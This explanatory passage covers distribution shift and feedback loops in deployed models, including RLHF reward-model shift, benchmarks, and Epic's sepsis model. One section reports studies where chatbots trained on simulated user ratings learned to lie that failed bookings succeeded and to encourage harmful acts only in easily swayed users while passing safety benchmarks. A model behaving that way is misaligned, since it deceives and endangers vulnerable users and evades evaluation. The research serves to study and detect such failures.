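Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable model if the loss is smooth and curves strongly enough, and if a small change in the model causes a small enough change in the data. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are close together. If any condition for convergence fails, retraining may never settle. The lender meets the convergence conditions, because each change in the forecast moves the next one by only a fifth as much. The article page fails the last condition, since a tiny change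 in predicted clicks can swap the two stories and double the clicks on one.

Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic warn in *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) that stable models can be far from optimal, and give methods for minimising performative risk directly. *When Predictions Shape Reality*, a 2026 review, adds that retraining can settle on an unfair model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability guarantees to cases where the data depend on every model deployed so far, as when months of recommendations have shaped a reader's habits.

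All of the original guarantees require the model's influence to be weak. Hardt (2026), in *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals*, studies what happens when it is strong. In his example, a platform predicts how long visitors will watch a video and shows videos with high predictions more prominently. Watch time then has two parts:

watch time = s + b × prediction

Here, s reflects the video's own quality, which he calls the stable signal, and b is the strength of the model's influence. Retraining replaces the old prediction with the watch time that prediction produced.

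Suppose s is 2 minutes and b is 0.5. If the first model predicts 10 minutes, later ones predict 7, 5.5 and 4.75, approaching 4. If the first predicts 0, later ones predict 2, 3 and 3.5, also approaching 4. The gap between the two sequences halves each round and is about 0.01 minutes after ten rounds. Under these assumptions, a bad early model has no lasting effect.

If b is 1.5, predictions instead grow without limit, from 10 minutes to 17, then 27.5, and so on. Hardt shows that a penalty on large predictions can prevent this. If the penalty halves each new prediction, the sequence again approaches 4 minutes. Actual watch time is then 8 minutes, so the prediction is too low, but the predictions still rank videos by quality if b is the same for every video.

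The ranking can fail if promotion helps some videos more than others. A video with s = 2 and b = 0.5 settles at 4 minutes without a penalty, while a better one with s = 3 and b = 0.1 settles at 3.3 minutes. The platform would favour the worse video indefinitely, whatever model it started with.

In Hardt's setting, unlike on the article page, a prediction's effect grows in proportion to its size. The starting model can matter permanently when a small lead brings a large jump in attention, for example by winning the top slot. Many real feeds probably fall between these two cases.

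Hardt also shows how to measure the model's influence from three successive models. In the sequence 10, 7, 5.5, the second change is half as large as the first, so b is 0.5. The stable signal is then 7 − 0.5 × 10 = 2. But if the video's appeal is also changing for outside reasons, the ratio of the two changes no longer equals b, and a developer can't tell from this sequence alone how much of the drift in watch times the system caused.

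### Why a reward model misjudges a later policy

Training a chatbot with a reward model creates a similar loop, often before anyone outside the company uses the chatbot. As training raises its scores, its answers stop resembling the early answers that the labellers compared.

Suppose an answer of x hundred words has a true value of x − x²/4, which rises up to 200 words and then falls. If early answers run from 50 to 150 words, a simple reward model may learn only that longer is better. A straight line through the true values at 50 and 150 words gives a 400-word answer a score of about 2.2, when its true value is 0. Training the chatbot on this reward model then pushes it towards long answers.

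Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treat this as an input shift for the reward model. People's judgement of each answer stays the same, but the mix of answers changes. If the reward model can't represent human judgement exactly, then even with unlimited labels it learns the best approximation for early answers, which is generally not the best one for later ones.

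Their correction reuses the old comparisons with importance weights. Let π₁ be the early policy and πᵢ the current one. For a comparison between answers a and b to the same prompt, the weight is

w = [πᵢ(a) · πᵢ(b)] / [π₁(a) · π₁(b)]

A developer can compute these probabilities from the two versions of the chatbot, so the method needs no new labels. It works in stages:

1. Train a reward model on the labelled comparisons.
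2. Train the chatbot against it.
3. Retrain the reward model on the same comparisons, with weights that favour answers the updated chatbot is likely to give.
4. Continue training the chatbot, now with a penalty for straying from its latest version instead of its original one.

The researchers tested the method on summaries and short chatbot answers. A larger reward model, rather than human judges, labeled the comparisons and chose between each final answer and a reference answer. The table gives the share of the trained model's final answers that were chosen over the reference.

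| Task and model | Standard training | Corrected training, three stages |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries, Pythia 1B | 62.9% | 73.6% |
| Summaries, Pythia 2.8B | 47.3% | 75.4% |
| Summaries, Pythia 6.9B | 64.9% | 79.8% |
| Summaries, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 80.5% | 89.6% |
| Chatbot, Pythia 1B | 21.3% | 24.5% |
| Chatbot, Qwen 2.5 1.5B | 66.1% | 69.5% |

The improvement is consistent, but the weights may explain little of it. In a separate comparison on summaries, standard training had a win rate of 59.6% and the full method 71.7%. Keeping the original reward model and changing only the penalty in step 4 raised the win rate to 67.5%, about two thirds of the gain. Weakening the penalty in standard training helped less.

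Ackermann and colleagues also flattened the weights by raising them to the power 0.001, because the raw weights varied too much. A pair of answers that had become a million times more likely then counted at most 1.4% more than a pair whose probability hadn't changed. Stronger weights did no better. The clearest support for the weighting comes from a toy problem with two-dimensional actions, where unflattened weights led to a nearly optimal policy while standard training got stuck. For language models, the overlap between early and later answers may be too small for weighting to help much.

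### A bound on the reward model's error

Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bound how much the reward model's error can grow. They call the problem reward shift, although in the terms used here it is mainly an input shift, because the true score of each answer stays fixed. Let E be the reward model's root-mean-square error on the early prompts and answers. On live prompts and the current policy's answers, the average score is wrong by at most

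C × E

where C is the square root of the average squared importance weight over the early data. Suppose a reward model has E = 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1, and the mix of requests shifts as it did for the assistant in earlier sections, where coding requests had a weight of 0.5 and advice requests a weight of 3. Then C = √(0.8 × 0.25 + 0.2 × 9) = 1.41, so the average score can be off by up to 0.141.

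Tang and colleagues also show that C is at most the product of one factor for prompts and one for answers. Suppose training raises the share of one kind of answer from 10% to 30% on every request. The factor for answers is then 1.20, the product is 1.70, and the bound becomes 0.17. A developer can compare the two factors to see whether new users or a changed chatbot poses the greater risk to the reward model.

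Large changes make the bound useless. If an answer that used to appear once in 10,000 replies now appears in half of them, the factor for answers alone is 50. The bound would then allow an average error of 5 on a scale that only goes up to 1. The developer also can't observe E directly, because comparisons don't reveal true scores. Still, the formula shows why fresh comparisons from the current chatbot can help more than extra comparisons of old answers, because fresh ones reduce C as well as E, and extra old ones can reduce only E.

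The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports that many reward models for mathematics and other multi-step reasoning also become less reliable when the subject, question difficulty or reasoning format changes.

### Training on feedback from easily swayed users

Live users judge the chatbot's current answers, so their feedback avoids some of these problems. But a chatbot trained on their ratings can also learn to influence them, and the GPT-4o episode suggests that ratings can reward flattery. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) used simulated users to test how extreme this behavior could become.

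The researchers started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a model with safety training. In each round, it talked to users played by other language models, which rated its answers. The researchers then trained it towards the highest-rated conversations and away from the lowest-rated ones, and used the updated model in the next round. The conversations were talks with a therapy chatbot, requests to book tickets, questions about whether to try something harmful for the first time, and political questions.

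Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The therapy chatbot encouraged drug use, violence or theft when the user wanted approval for it. In the booking conversations, the tool always failed, but users couldn't see this and tended to give bad ratings when the model admitted it, so the model learned to claim that the booking had succeeded or to talk the user out of the trip.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded such behaviour, which is unrealistic for therapy. In a second experiment, Williams and colleagues made only 2% of therapy users easy to sway. The model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in those users while still giving everyone else appropriate advice. It identified them from background information in the prompt that described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot. The effect persisted when the description didn't call them gullible.

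Being rare does little to protect easily swayed users. Suppose they make up 2% of users and rate encouragement 0.9 and caution 0.3, while everyone else rates encouragement 0.1 and caution 0.8. A model that must treat all users alike does best by being cautious, with an average rating of 0.79. A model that can tell the groups apart can encourage only the easily swayed users, which raises the average just slightly, to 0.802, but raises the rating by 0.6 in each conversation with one of them. Training therefore rewards encouraging these users however few they are, although finding enough examples takes longer when there are fewer of them.

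Mixing in standard safety data did little to reduce the harm, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Using another language model to filter out harmful conversations before training often helped, but in the booking conversations it led the model to replace lying with subtler attempts to discourage the user from booking.

Standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity mostly missed the problem. When 2% of therapy users were easy to sway, the trained model's scores were no different from the original model's. Adding safety data improved the scores but did not make the therapy chatbot much safer. An average over all users would also hide the behaviour, because a random sample of 100 conversations would contain only about two with the affected group.

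The main weakness of these experiments is that no real person took part. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that some of the simulated feedback is unrealistic, especially in the conversations about trying something harmful. They argue that this matters less if training can target a small minority, since only a few real users would have to respond this way. But the chatbot would also have to recognise those users, and real conversations may contain weaker clues than a written description of the user's character.

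### Which models learn to exploit users

In the follow-up *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*, Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) trained 11 models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters. They adapted three of the earlier kinds of conversation, made half of the users easy to sway, and measured how much more harmfully each model treated those users than the others.

Larger models were safer in the therapy conversations (rank correlation between size and harm of −0.84) but less safe in the conversations about trying something harmful (+0.81) and in the political ones (+0.72). The therapy prompts stated that the model was a therapy chatbot and that the user was vulnerable. In the other two cases, the model had to infer from the user's writing style what kind of answer would please them.

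To test this explanation, Eshuijs and colleagues gradually made the advice conversations more like the therapy ones. Telling the model it was a therapist removed the link between size and harm. Larger models became safer, roughly as in the therapy conversations, only once the researchers also described the user's vulnerability and removed the differences in writing style. So larger models seem better at responding to explicit warnings, but also at picking up subtle signs that a user wants approval.

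Size alone did not protect the models even in therapy conversations. Two models of about 7 billion parameters without safety training became about as harmful as the smallest chatbots, while safety-trained chatbots of the same size showed little or no such harm. The training method may have helped protect the safety-trained chatbots, because it compared five answers to the same prompt and could reinforce harmful advice only if the model already gave it occasionally. Each run produced about 1,500 answers to easily swayed users, so a kind of harmful answer that a model gave once in 10,000 tries had only a 14% chance of appearing during a run. Williams and colleagues selected the extremes from 160 conversations with different prompts in each round, which gave a rare but popular answer a better chance of entering the training data.

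These results also rest on simulated ratings, and a second language model often disagreed with the one that supplied them. But they add to the evidence that tests before live training can miss the risk. Most of the seven safety benchmarks did not predict which models would become harmful. A sycophancy benchmark predicted this for the advice conversations but not for therapy. Three models from the same family, with 4, 7 and 14 billion parameters, all treated the two groups of therapy users alike at first. After training on the same kind of feedback, the 4-billion-parameter model exploited easily swayed users more than the smallest models in its family did, while the two larger models exploited them much less.

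## How much performance is lost in practice

Measured losses range from about one percentage point of accuracy to more than thirty. Most figures come from benchmarks, in which researchers train a model on one part of a labelled dataset and test it on another, such as records from a different hospital or state. Fewer come from systems in daily use. In both, the size of the loss depends partly on which cases are compared, since a model can score lower on new cases simply because they are harder.

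### Images and code

An early benchmark, *WILDS* (2020), contains ten datasets with shifts from real applications. The table gives the results of ordinary training on five of them.

| Task | Shift | Measure | Score without the shift | Score with the shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Find tumours in tissue images | New hospital | Accuracy | 93.2% | 70.3% |
| Identify animals in photos | New cameras | Macro F1 | 47.0% | 31.0% |
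| Find heads of wheat in photos | New countries | Accuracy | 63.3% | 49.6% |
| Classify land use in satellite images | Later years | Accuracy in the worst region | 48.6% | 32.3% |
| Complete Python code | New code repositories | Accuracy on class and method names | 75.4% | 67.9% |

Macro F1 combines missed animals and false identifications into one score per species, then averages those scores, so rare species count as much as common ones.

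The image shifts are mainly input shifts. Hospitals stain tissue differently, and cameras differ in angle and lighting, but the correct label for a given image doesn't depend on where it came from. There is also some label shift, because the mix of animals varies from camera to camera.

Wheat is harder to detect where it grows densely, so a model could do worse in a new country even if it had been trained there. The researchers therefore trained a second model on a mix of early images and images from the new countries, then tested both models on the new countries. The model trained on the mix scored 63.3% and the original scored 49.6%, so the 13.7-point gap is due to the missing training data rather than harder images. The satellite comparison works the same way. For tumours, however, the 93.2% comes from tests at the training hospitals, so some of the 22.9-point gap could be due to harder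 images at the new hospital.

These figures probably overstate what a typical system would lose, because the researchers chose datasets with large drops and left out others whose shifts made little difference.

### Losses that an average hides

Another *WILDS* dataset tests whether a model can recognise toxic comments on news articles. Average accuracy was 92.2%. *WILDS* also grouped the comments by whether they were toxic and which of eight demographic identities they mentioned, such as Black, Christian or female. Accuracy in the worst group was 56.0%. A training method that concentrates on the worst group raised this to 70.0%.

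A developer can easily miss a large loss in a small group of users, because each group affects the average only in proportion to its size. If accuracy fell from 92% to 56% for 5% of users and stayed the same for everyone else, overall accuracy would fall by 1.8 percentage points.

A gap in accuracy between groups isn't always caused by distribution shift. A model that predicted star ratings from Amazon reviews had an average accuracy of 71.9%, but for a tenth of reviewers its accuracy was 53.8% or lower. The gap was similar for reviewers in the training data, so new reviewers did not cause it.

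*WILDS* gives another example, a model trained on records of New York police stops to predict whether a pedestrian had a weapon. The model did worst on Black and Hispanic pedestrians, who made up more than 90% of the stops. Training a model specifically on the worst-affected groups did not narrow the gap. *WILDS* suggests that the data for these groups are noisier, possibly because of biased policing. More data of the same kind would not solve that problem.

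Checking each group before launch can also miss a later loss. In the satellite data, performance differences between regions appeared only on images from later years, so a developer who compared regions on images from the training period would have missed them.

### Records about people

Many deployed models use tabular data, meaning records with a fixed set of fields, such as a patient's age and test results. *Benchmarking Distribution Shift in Tabular Data with TableShift* (Gardner, Popović and Schmidt, 2023) presents 15 yes-or-no prediction tasks with such data. With a well-tuned standard model, the median drop in accuracy was 5.1 points. The smallest was 1.3 points, for predicting income in a different region of the United States. The largest was 34.5 points, for predicting whether students at other schools would answer their next question correctly. TableShift includes only tasks with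 a statistically significant gap, so it can't show how often a shift does no harm.

The performance gap tended to be larger when the frequency of the outcome changed more, with a correlation of 0.71. It had no clear relationship with the size of the change in P(X) or P(Y | X). This might suggest that label shift causes most of the performance loss in tabular models.

Liu, Wang and colleagues, in *On the Need for a Language Describing Distribution Shifts*, reached a different conclusion with a benchmark called WhyShift. In 169 pairs of early and live datasets where performance fell by more than 8 points, they found that reward shift was usually the main cause (80% of the time according to the paper's introduction, 87.2% according to its results). The table shows seven examples, using the best configuration of a standard model.

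| Subject | Early data | Live data | Drop in accuracy | Share due to reward shift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | California | Puerto Rico | 10.3 points | 89% |
| Moving home | Mississippi | Hawaii | 8.3 points | 82% |
| Taxi trips | New York City | Bogotá | 16.1 points | 100% |
| Public health insurance | Nebraska | Louisiana | 16.5 points | 62% |
| Road accidents | California | Oregon | 21.6 points | 60% |
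| Public health insurance | 2010 | 2017 | 6.4 points | 13% |
| Income in California | Mostly people aged 25 or under | Mostly older people | 11.2 points | 0% |

The last example is artificial. Liu and colleagues created it because they found so few natural cases in which input shift dominated.

They suggest that reward shift is common in tabular data because the records leave out many factors that affect the outcome. Two people with the same age, job and education can earn different amounts in California and Puerto Rico, since wages also depend on the local economy. An image, by contrast, usually contains everything a person needs to label it.

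The two benchmarks conflict less than they seem to. If people with the same job and education earn less in Puerto Rico, a smaller share of them will earn above $50,000, so reward shift also changes how often the outcome occurs. Gardner and colleagues' correlation therefore doesn't show that the typical features of each outcome stayed the same, as label shift requires. A change in frequency can also alter accuracy without making the model any less suitable. For example, a detector that never raises an alarm becomes less accurate when the events it should detect become more common. The TableShift gap includes this effect because it compares two populations directly.

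WhyShift also includes a fairer comparison. Relative regret measures how much larger a model's error is on live data than the error of the best model trained on live data:

relative regret = (error of the early model on live data / error of the best live model on live data) − 1

If the early model errs on 24% of live cases and the best live model on 20%, relative regret is 20%. Harder live cases raise both models' error rates, so they don't create regret by themselves. On five older benchmarks, Liu and colleagues trained a model on the largest demographic group and tested it on the smallest. Relative regret was small, so a model trained on the smallest group would have done little better.

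### Attributing a loss to its cause

The shares in the WhyShift table come from the method of Cai and colleagues, which uses a shared mix of inputs. With equal numbers of early and live cases, it works in three steps:

1. Train a classifier to estimate the probability π that an input comes from the live data.
2. Give each early case the weight π and each live case the weight 1 − π. Both sets then have the same mix of inputs.
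3. Measure the original model's error on each weighted set. The difference is the loss from reward shift, and the rest of the drop is the loss from input shift.

For the assistant in earlier sections, π is one third for a coding request and three quarters for a request for advice. These values give the same shared mix as before, with 64% coding. The classifier makes the method practical for records with many fields, where a developer can't list and count every kind of input.

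Cai and colleagues tested whether the method could find a known cause. They deleted education from census records and trained a model to predict employment in West Virginia. It was 70% accurate there but only 61% in Maryland, where people tend to have more education. The method attributed a substantial part of the loss to reward shift. When they restored the education field and retrained on West Virginia data, accuracy in Maryland rose to 70%. A large reward shift in tabular data can therefore mean that a useful field is missing, and adding it may cost less than collecting enough local records to train a new model.

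The remedy for input shift depended on how much the early and live inputs overlapped. In one test, all the training records came from people aged 25 or under, and the model was 66% accurate on the general population. Training on records from people of all ages raised accuracy to 73%. In another test, the training data included older people but had too many young ones, and reweighting the existing records was enough to raise accuracy from 69% to 80%.

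Liu and colleagues used a related approach to find where reward shift was greatest. They trained one income model on California and another on Puerto Rico, then looked for people for whom the two models gave different predictions. The largest differences were among college-educated people in business and education jobs. A company with money to label only a few hundred live cases could start with this group.

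Some attempts to correct input shift create another problem. Cai and colleagues examined a method that trains a satellite image classifier to represent early and live images similarly enough that they are hard to tell apart. The method reduced the loss from input shift, but the same representation then corresponded to different labels in the two periods. Accuracy on the later images was no better than with ordinary training.

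In *On the Need of a Modeling Language for Distribution Shifts* (2023), a later version of the WhyShift study, robust training methods did no better than ordinary ones, and the choice of underlying model mattered more. *LLM Embeddings Improve Test-time Adaptation* (2024) reports that language models without labelled examples struggle when the relationship between records and outcomes varies from place to place.

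### When the loss is predictable

A loss does less harm if developers can predict it. In *Accuracy on the Line*, Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021) trained more than 3,000 models, mostly for recognising images, and compared each model's accuracy on early and live data. On many datasets, the models fell almost exactly on a straight line when the two accuracies were plotted against each other. The researchers first rescaled the accuracies with the probit transformation, which converts each one to a point on the normal distribution and so spreads out values near 0% and 100%.

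Suppose one model is 80% accurate on early data and 70% on live data, and another is 90% accurate on early data and 82% on live data. The line through these two points predicts that a model with 95% accuracy on early data will have about 89% on live data, so the developer knows roughly how large the drop will be.

For the satellite images, the line explained 98.4% of the variation in rescaled live accuracy. For a new set of test images collected the same way as ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, it explained 99.6%. In tests on several datasets, changing a model's size, training it for longer or giving it more early data moved the model along the line without changing the line. In these cases, improvements from a larger model carried over to live data, but no more efficiently than other improvements.

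Models pretrained on a larger and more varied dataset followed the same line as other models on satellite images but a different line on the animal photos. A developer who adopts a pretrained model therefore can't assume that a line fitted to older models still applies.

The tumour images were the main exception. Models that were 95% accurate at the training hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at the new hospital. Since some models reached 95%, the new hospital's images can't have been much harder in themselves. Strongly altering the training images, a common way to make models less sensitive to appearance, reduced the variation in live accuracy but did not eliminate it.

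The line also fits poorly when reward shift is strong. In the five WhyShift examples where reward shift accounted for most of the loss, a straight line explained between 4% and 51% of the variation in live accuracy. In the two where input shift dominated, it explained 75% and 84%. A model that learns the relationship between jobs and income in California more precisely may not predict income any better in Puerto Rico, where the relationship is different.

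Gardner and colleagues found a correlation of 0.81 between early and live accuracy in TableShift. They pooled all 15 tasks, so much of the correlation could arise because some tasks are easier than others on both early and live data. The correlation therefore may not show whether the better of two models on early data for a single task will also be better on live data, which is what a developer choosing between them needs to know.

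Models with higher early accuracy can even have lower live accuracy. *Accuracy on the wrong line* (Sanyal, Hu and colleagues, 2024) showed that this can happen when training labels contain errors and inputs contain irrelevant features. Both conditions are plausible when the labels come from hired annotators, which is a reason to test the relationship between early and live accuracy on some live cases before relying on it.

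### A sepsis alarm in hundreds of hospitals

Epic Systems sells hospitals electronic record software and predictive models, including one that estimates a patient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Healthcare IT News' *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*, Epic developed and validated the first version of the sepsis model on 405,000 patient encounters.

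Andrew Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan tested this version on their own hospital's patients in a 2021 study. They measured its area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), the probability that a patient who develops sepsis gets a higher score than one who doesn't, where 0.5 is chance. They found an AUROC of 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. Because AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients, not how often its alarms are right, MedCity News (2021) was wrong to report that the model classified 63% of patients correctly.

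The study covered 38,455 hospitalisations, and patients developed sepsis in 6.6% of them. At the alarm threshold the team tested, the model caught 33% of the sepsis cases, or about 840, and missed about 1,700. 12% of its alarms were correct, and about 6,100 were false. The model also identified only 7% of the patients whose sepsis doctors had missed, according to MedCity News, so it added little to what staff already knew.

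Label shift alone can't explain the fall in AUROC, which is the probability that the model ranks a random septic patient above a random non-septic one. That probability doesn't depend on how common sepsis is, provided that septic patients look the same in both hospitals and so do non-septic patients.

The two studies also labeled sepsis differently. Epic used billing codes, while the Michigan team looked for clinical evidence such as organ dysfunction. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong but called billing codes an imprecise definition. The same patient with the same score could count as a success in one study and an error in the other, so part of the gap is a reward shift.

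Timing matters for a similar reason. The first version used antibiotic orders as an input. Doctors often order antibiotics because they already suspect sepsis, so the score can rise after they have recognised the problem. If the labelled onset of sepsis is later still, the evaluation counts the prediction as a success even though it came too late to help. Epic's and Michigan's figures differ in patients, labels and timing, so a researcher can't tell from them how much each difference contributed to the gap without scoring the same patients under both definitions.

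The Michigan result was not unusual. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) combined independent researchers' studies of five Epic models.

| What the model predicts | AUROC reported by Epic | Combined AUROC in independent studies |
|---|---|---|
| Deterioration in hospital | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Sepsis (first version) | 0.76–0.83 | 0.65 |
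| Unplanned readmission | 0.73 | 0.70 |
| Need for end-of-life care | 0.89 | 0.76 |
| Missed appointments | 0.77 | 0.62 |

The deterioration model lost almost no performance on average, although its AUROC ranged from 0.63 to 0.85 between groups of patients. The sepsis model's AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.72 within one group of nine hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites a wider range of 0.47 to 0.83 in outside tests.

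The spectrum effect described earlier may explain part of the loss for end-of-life care, because two of the three independent studies, which found AUROCs of 0.73 and 0.71, included only people with cancer. The third study covered adults aged 65 or older, a group closer to the model's general use, and found 0.82. That is still below Epic's 0.89, but the gap is about half the size of the gap between Epic's figure and the combined one.

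Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital encounters in four health systems. Epic had reported an AUROC between 0.83 and 0.86. The table uses the score threshold at which the model catches 60% of sepsis cases in each system.

| Health system | AUROC | Threshold needed | Share of flagged patients with sepsis |
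|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

At two of the health systems, the new version did better than Epic had reported. The first version did worse than the new one at every health system, with an AUROC between 0.65 and 0.84. The comparison is fair because the first version ran silently on the same patients, with the same definition of sepsis. But each health system had tuned the new version on its own past patients before using it, so the results don't show how well it would do without local data. The study also left out the 10% to 30% of sepsis cases in which patients met the criteria in their first hour without a blood count.

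Although the model ranked patients well, the same score did not mean the same thing at every hospital. A hospital like Michigan needs a threshold of 14 to catch 60% of its cases, so it would catch fewer with Emory's threshold of 37. The results also look much worse over a shorter period. The model recalculates each patient's score every 15 minutes, and when Wong and colleagues counted every score separately, only one in 24 to 69 high scores came within four hours before sepsis. By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the second version of the model, while more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the first.

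### Chatbots in the hands of real users

Researchers often test a chatbot by sending each question to a model with no memory of earlier conversations, but real users may have a chat history that changes the answer. In *The inadequacy of offline large language model evaluations*, Wang, Ho and Koyejo (2025) asked 400 ChatGPT users and 400 Gemini users to paste 13 prompts into their own accounts, and sent the same prompts to the same models without any user history.

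Answers varied more between real accounts than they did without user history. When the prompt asked for recommended companies, Tesla appeared in 93% of answers from models without user history and 35% of answers from models in people's accounts. The typed question was the same, but the background information given to the model differed, so this is a form of input shift.

Answers can vary more without being less accurate, since people with different interests may benefit from different recommendations. Only four of the 13 prompts had a correct answer, and the researchers chose those four because the models' answers already varied. The experiment therefore gives no general estimate of how much accuracy falls in real accounts.

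A second test with simulated users provides some evidence of a loss. Wang and colleagues added either past conversations or a short user profile to 514 exam questions, and Gemini 2.0 Flash scored consistently lower than it did without them. The range of its scores across ten simulated users was comparable to the 3.7-point difference between the first and fifth models on a public leaderboard. This variation between users doesn't show that the leaderboard's order would change, because the researchers didn't run the other models with the same histories and compare average scores.

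*Clinical Knowledge in LLMs Does Not Translate to Human Interactions* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2025) reports a much larger loss. The researchers gave 1,298 members of the public descriptions of medical situations and asked them what condition the patient might have and what kind of care to seek. They randomly assigned each participant to one of three language models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+) or to a control group that could use any source.

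| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right kind of care |
|---|---|---|
| Language models alone | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same models | Under 34.5% | Under 44.2% |

People with a language model did no better than the control group on either question. The situations and correct answers were the same whether a model worked alone or with a person, so neither harder cases nor a change in labels can explain the loss. One difference was an input shift: each model received the whole description when it worked alone, but only what the person thought to mention when it worked with someone. The person then also had to pick out the useful part of the reply and act on it, a step that is absent when a model is tested alone.

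The participants were imagining an illness, and someone with real symptoms might describe them better or worse. The models also date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking for missing details. A higher score on the written cases would not show whether newer models ask better questions, because the older models could already name a relevant condition in nearly all of those cases.

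## Forecasting live behaviour before full release

Researchers found most of the losses in the previous section only by comparing a system's outputs with labels from the new setting. Before release, developers usually have no such labels, but they may have plenty of unlabelled live inputs, for example from an earlier version of the product.

### The limit of unlabelled data

In the assistant example, live requests are 40% coding and 60% advice. If live users judge the answers exactly as the early labellers did, the assistant's error is 14%. If they reject 30% of the advice instead of 20%, its error is 20%. The requests, the answers and the assistant's confidence in each answer are identical in both cases. Any calculation from unlabelled data therefore gives the same result in both, however many requests it uses. If that result is 14%, it is 6 points too low in the second case.

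*An introduction to domain adaptation and transfer learning* (2018) gives the example of a model that predicts whether flu patients will recover or develop complications. When doctors later start counting other problems as complications too, some correct predictions become errors, even though the patients look the same as before.

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, even with perfect knowledge of the early data and the live inputs, a developer can work out the live accuracy of any given model only if assumptions about the shift leave a single possible P(Y | X). Input shift and label shift both meet this condition, but they give different answers. In the spam example, where a phrase rises from 12% to 26% of mail, a filter that flags the phrase has an error of 19% under input shift and 38% under label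 shift.

Other methods rely on the model's own confidence. Garg and colleagues choose a confidence threshold so that the share of early answers below it equals the early error rate, then use the share of live answers below it as the forecast error rate. For the assistant, 8% of early answers would fall below the threshold. If 14% of live answers do, the forecast is 14%. On a range of image and text datasets, this method was two to four times as accurate as earlier ones. *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models* (Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues, 2026) adjusts the confidence separately for each class, which helps when some classes are rare. It mainly tests changes in how people capture images, such as a different scanner. Both methods assume that a given level of confidence means about the same thing before and after the shift. If users become stricter about advice,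 the assistant's confidence doesn't change, so the forecast stays at 14%.

*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues, 2026) reports what happens when a method makes the wrong assumption. The researchers used a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel, and simulated two changes that lower recorded activity. In one, customers really were less active, which makes them more likely to cancel. In the other, a data fault recorded zero activity for a random half of customers, whose behaviour hadn't changed. The table gives the average error in the estimated F1 score, which combines false alarms and missed cases on a scale from 0 to 1.

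| What changed | Assume the score is unchanged | Assume input shift | Assume only the recording changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' behaviour | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Recording of their activity | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method worked well only for the change it assumes. When both changes happened together, assuming that the score had stayed the same gave the best estimate. Leest and colleagues recommend tracking faults in the data processing directly, because the recorded values alone aren't enough to determine why they shifted.

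### Shadow runs, trials and staged release

To find out how live labels differ from early ones, a developer has to collect some live labels. Collection methods vary in how many people they expose to the new system.

In a shadow run, the new system receives live inputs but nobody acts on its outputs. This reveals the real mix of inputs, along with crashes, slow responses and disagreements with the current system. It also measures accuracy if the outcome doesn't depend on the output. The hospitals in the previous section ran the first version of the sepsis model this way, and researchers could later check which patients had developed sepsis. But a shadow run can't measure how users react to the new system's outputs, because they never see them.

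A small trial gives some users the new system's outputs, so it measures how they react. It measures only what the developer records, which is why GPT-4o's user test missed sycophancy.

In a staged release, the developer raises the share of users in steps, such as 1%, 10% and 50%, and stops if something goes wrong. If a product has a million conversations a day and one in 1,000 goes wrong, the 1% stage produces about 10 failures a day, compared with 1,000 after a full release. Later stages can reveal rarer failures and effects that appear only when many people use the system at once.

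OpenAI released GPT-5.6 as a limited preview and kept testing it before making it more widely available. Preview users, like any early group, may be unusual. If a developer invites the first 1% of users and lets anyone join the next 10%, the second stage adds both more users and different kinds of users, and either could change the failure rate.

### How large a trial must be

Suppose a failure occurs once in 10,000 interactions. The chance that a trial of n interactions contains at least one is

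1 − (1 − 1/10,000)ⁿ

For 1,000 interactions this is 9.5%, so about nine out of ten such trials would contain no failures.

A trial without failures also leaves a wide range of failure rates possible. If the true rate is p, the chance of no failures in n interactions is (1 − p)ⁿ. That chance falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because −ln 0.05 is about 3. After 1,000 interactions with no failures, the rate could be as high as about 0.3%, or 3,000 failures a day for a product with a million daily interactions.

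| Interactions in the trial | Chance of including a 1-in-10,000 failure | Upper limit on the rate if there are no failures |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 9.5% | 0.3% |
| 10,000 | 63% | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 95% | 0.01% |
| 100,000 | Over 99.9% | 0.003% |

These figures hold only if somebody recognises the failure when it happens. If reviewers notice only one failure in ten, the 9.5% drops to about 1%. The interactions must also be independent. Suppose a chatbot fails only with the 2% of users who are easy to sway. A trial of 1,000 conversations with 50 people has a 36% chance of including none of those users, while a trial with 1,000 different people would almost certainly include some.

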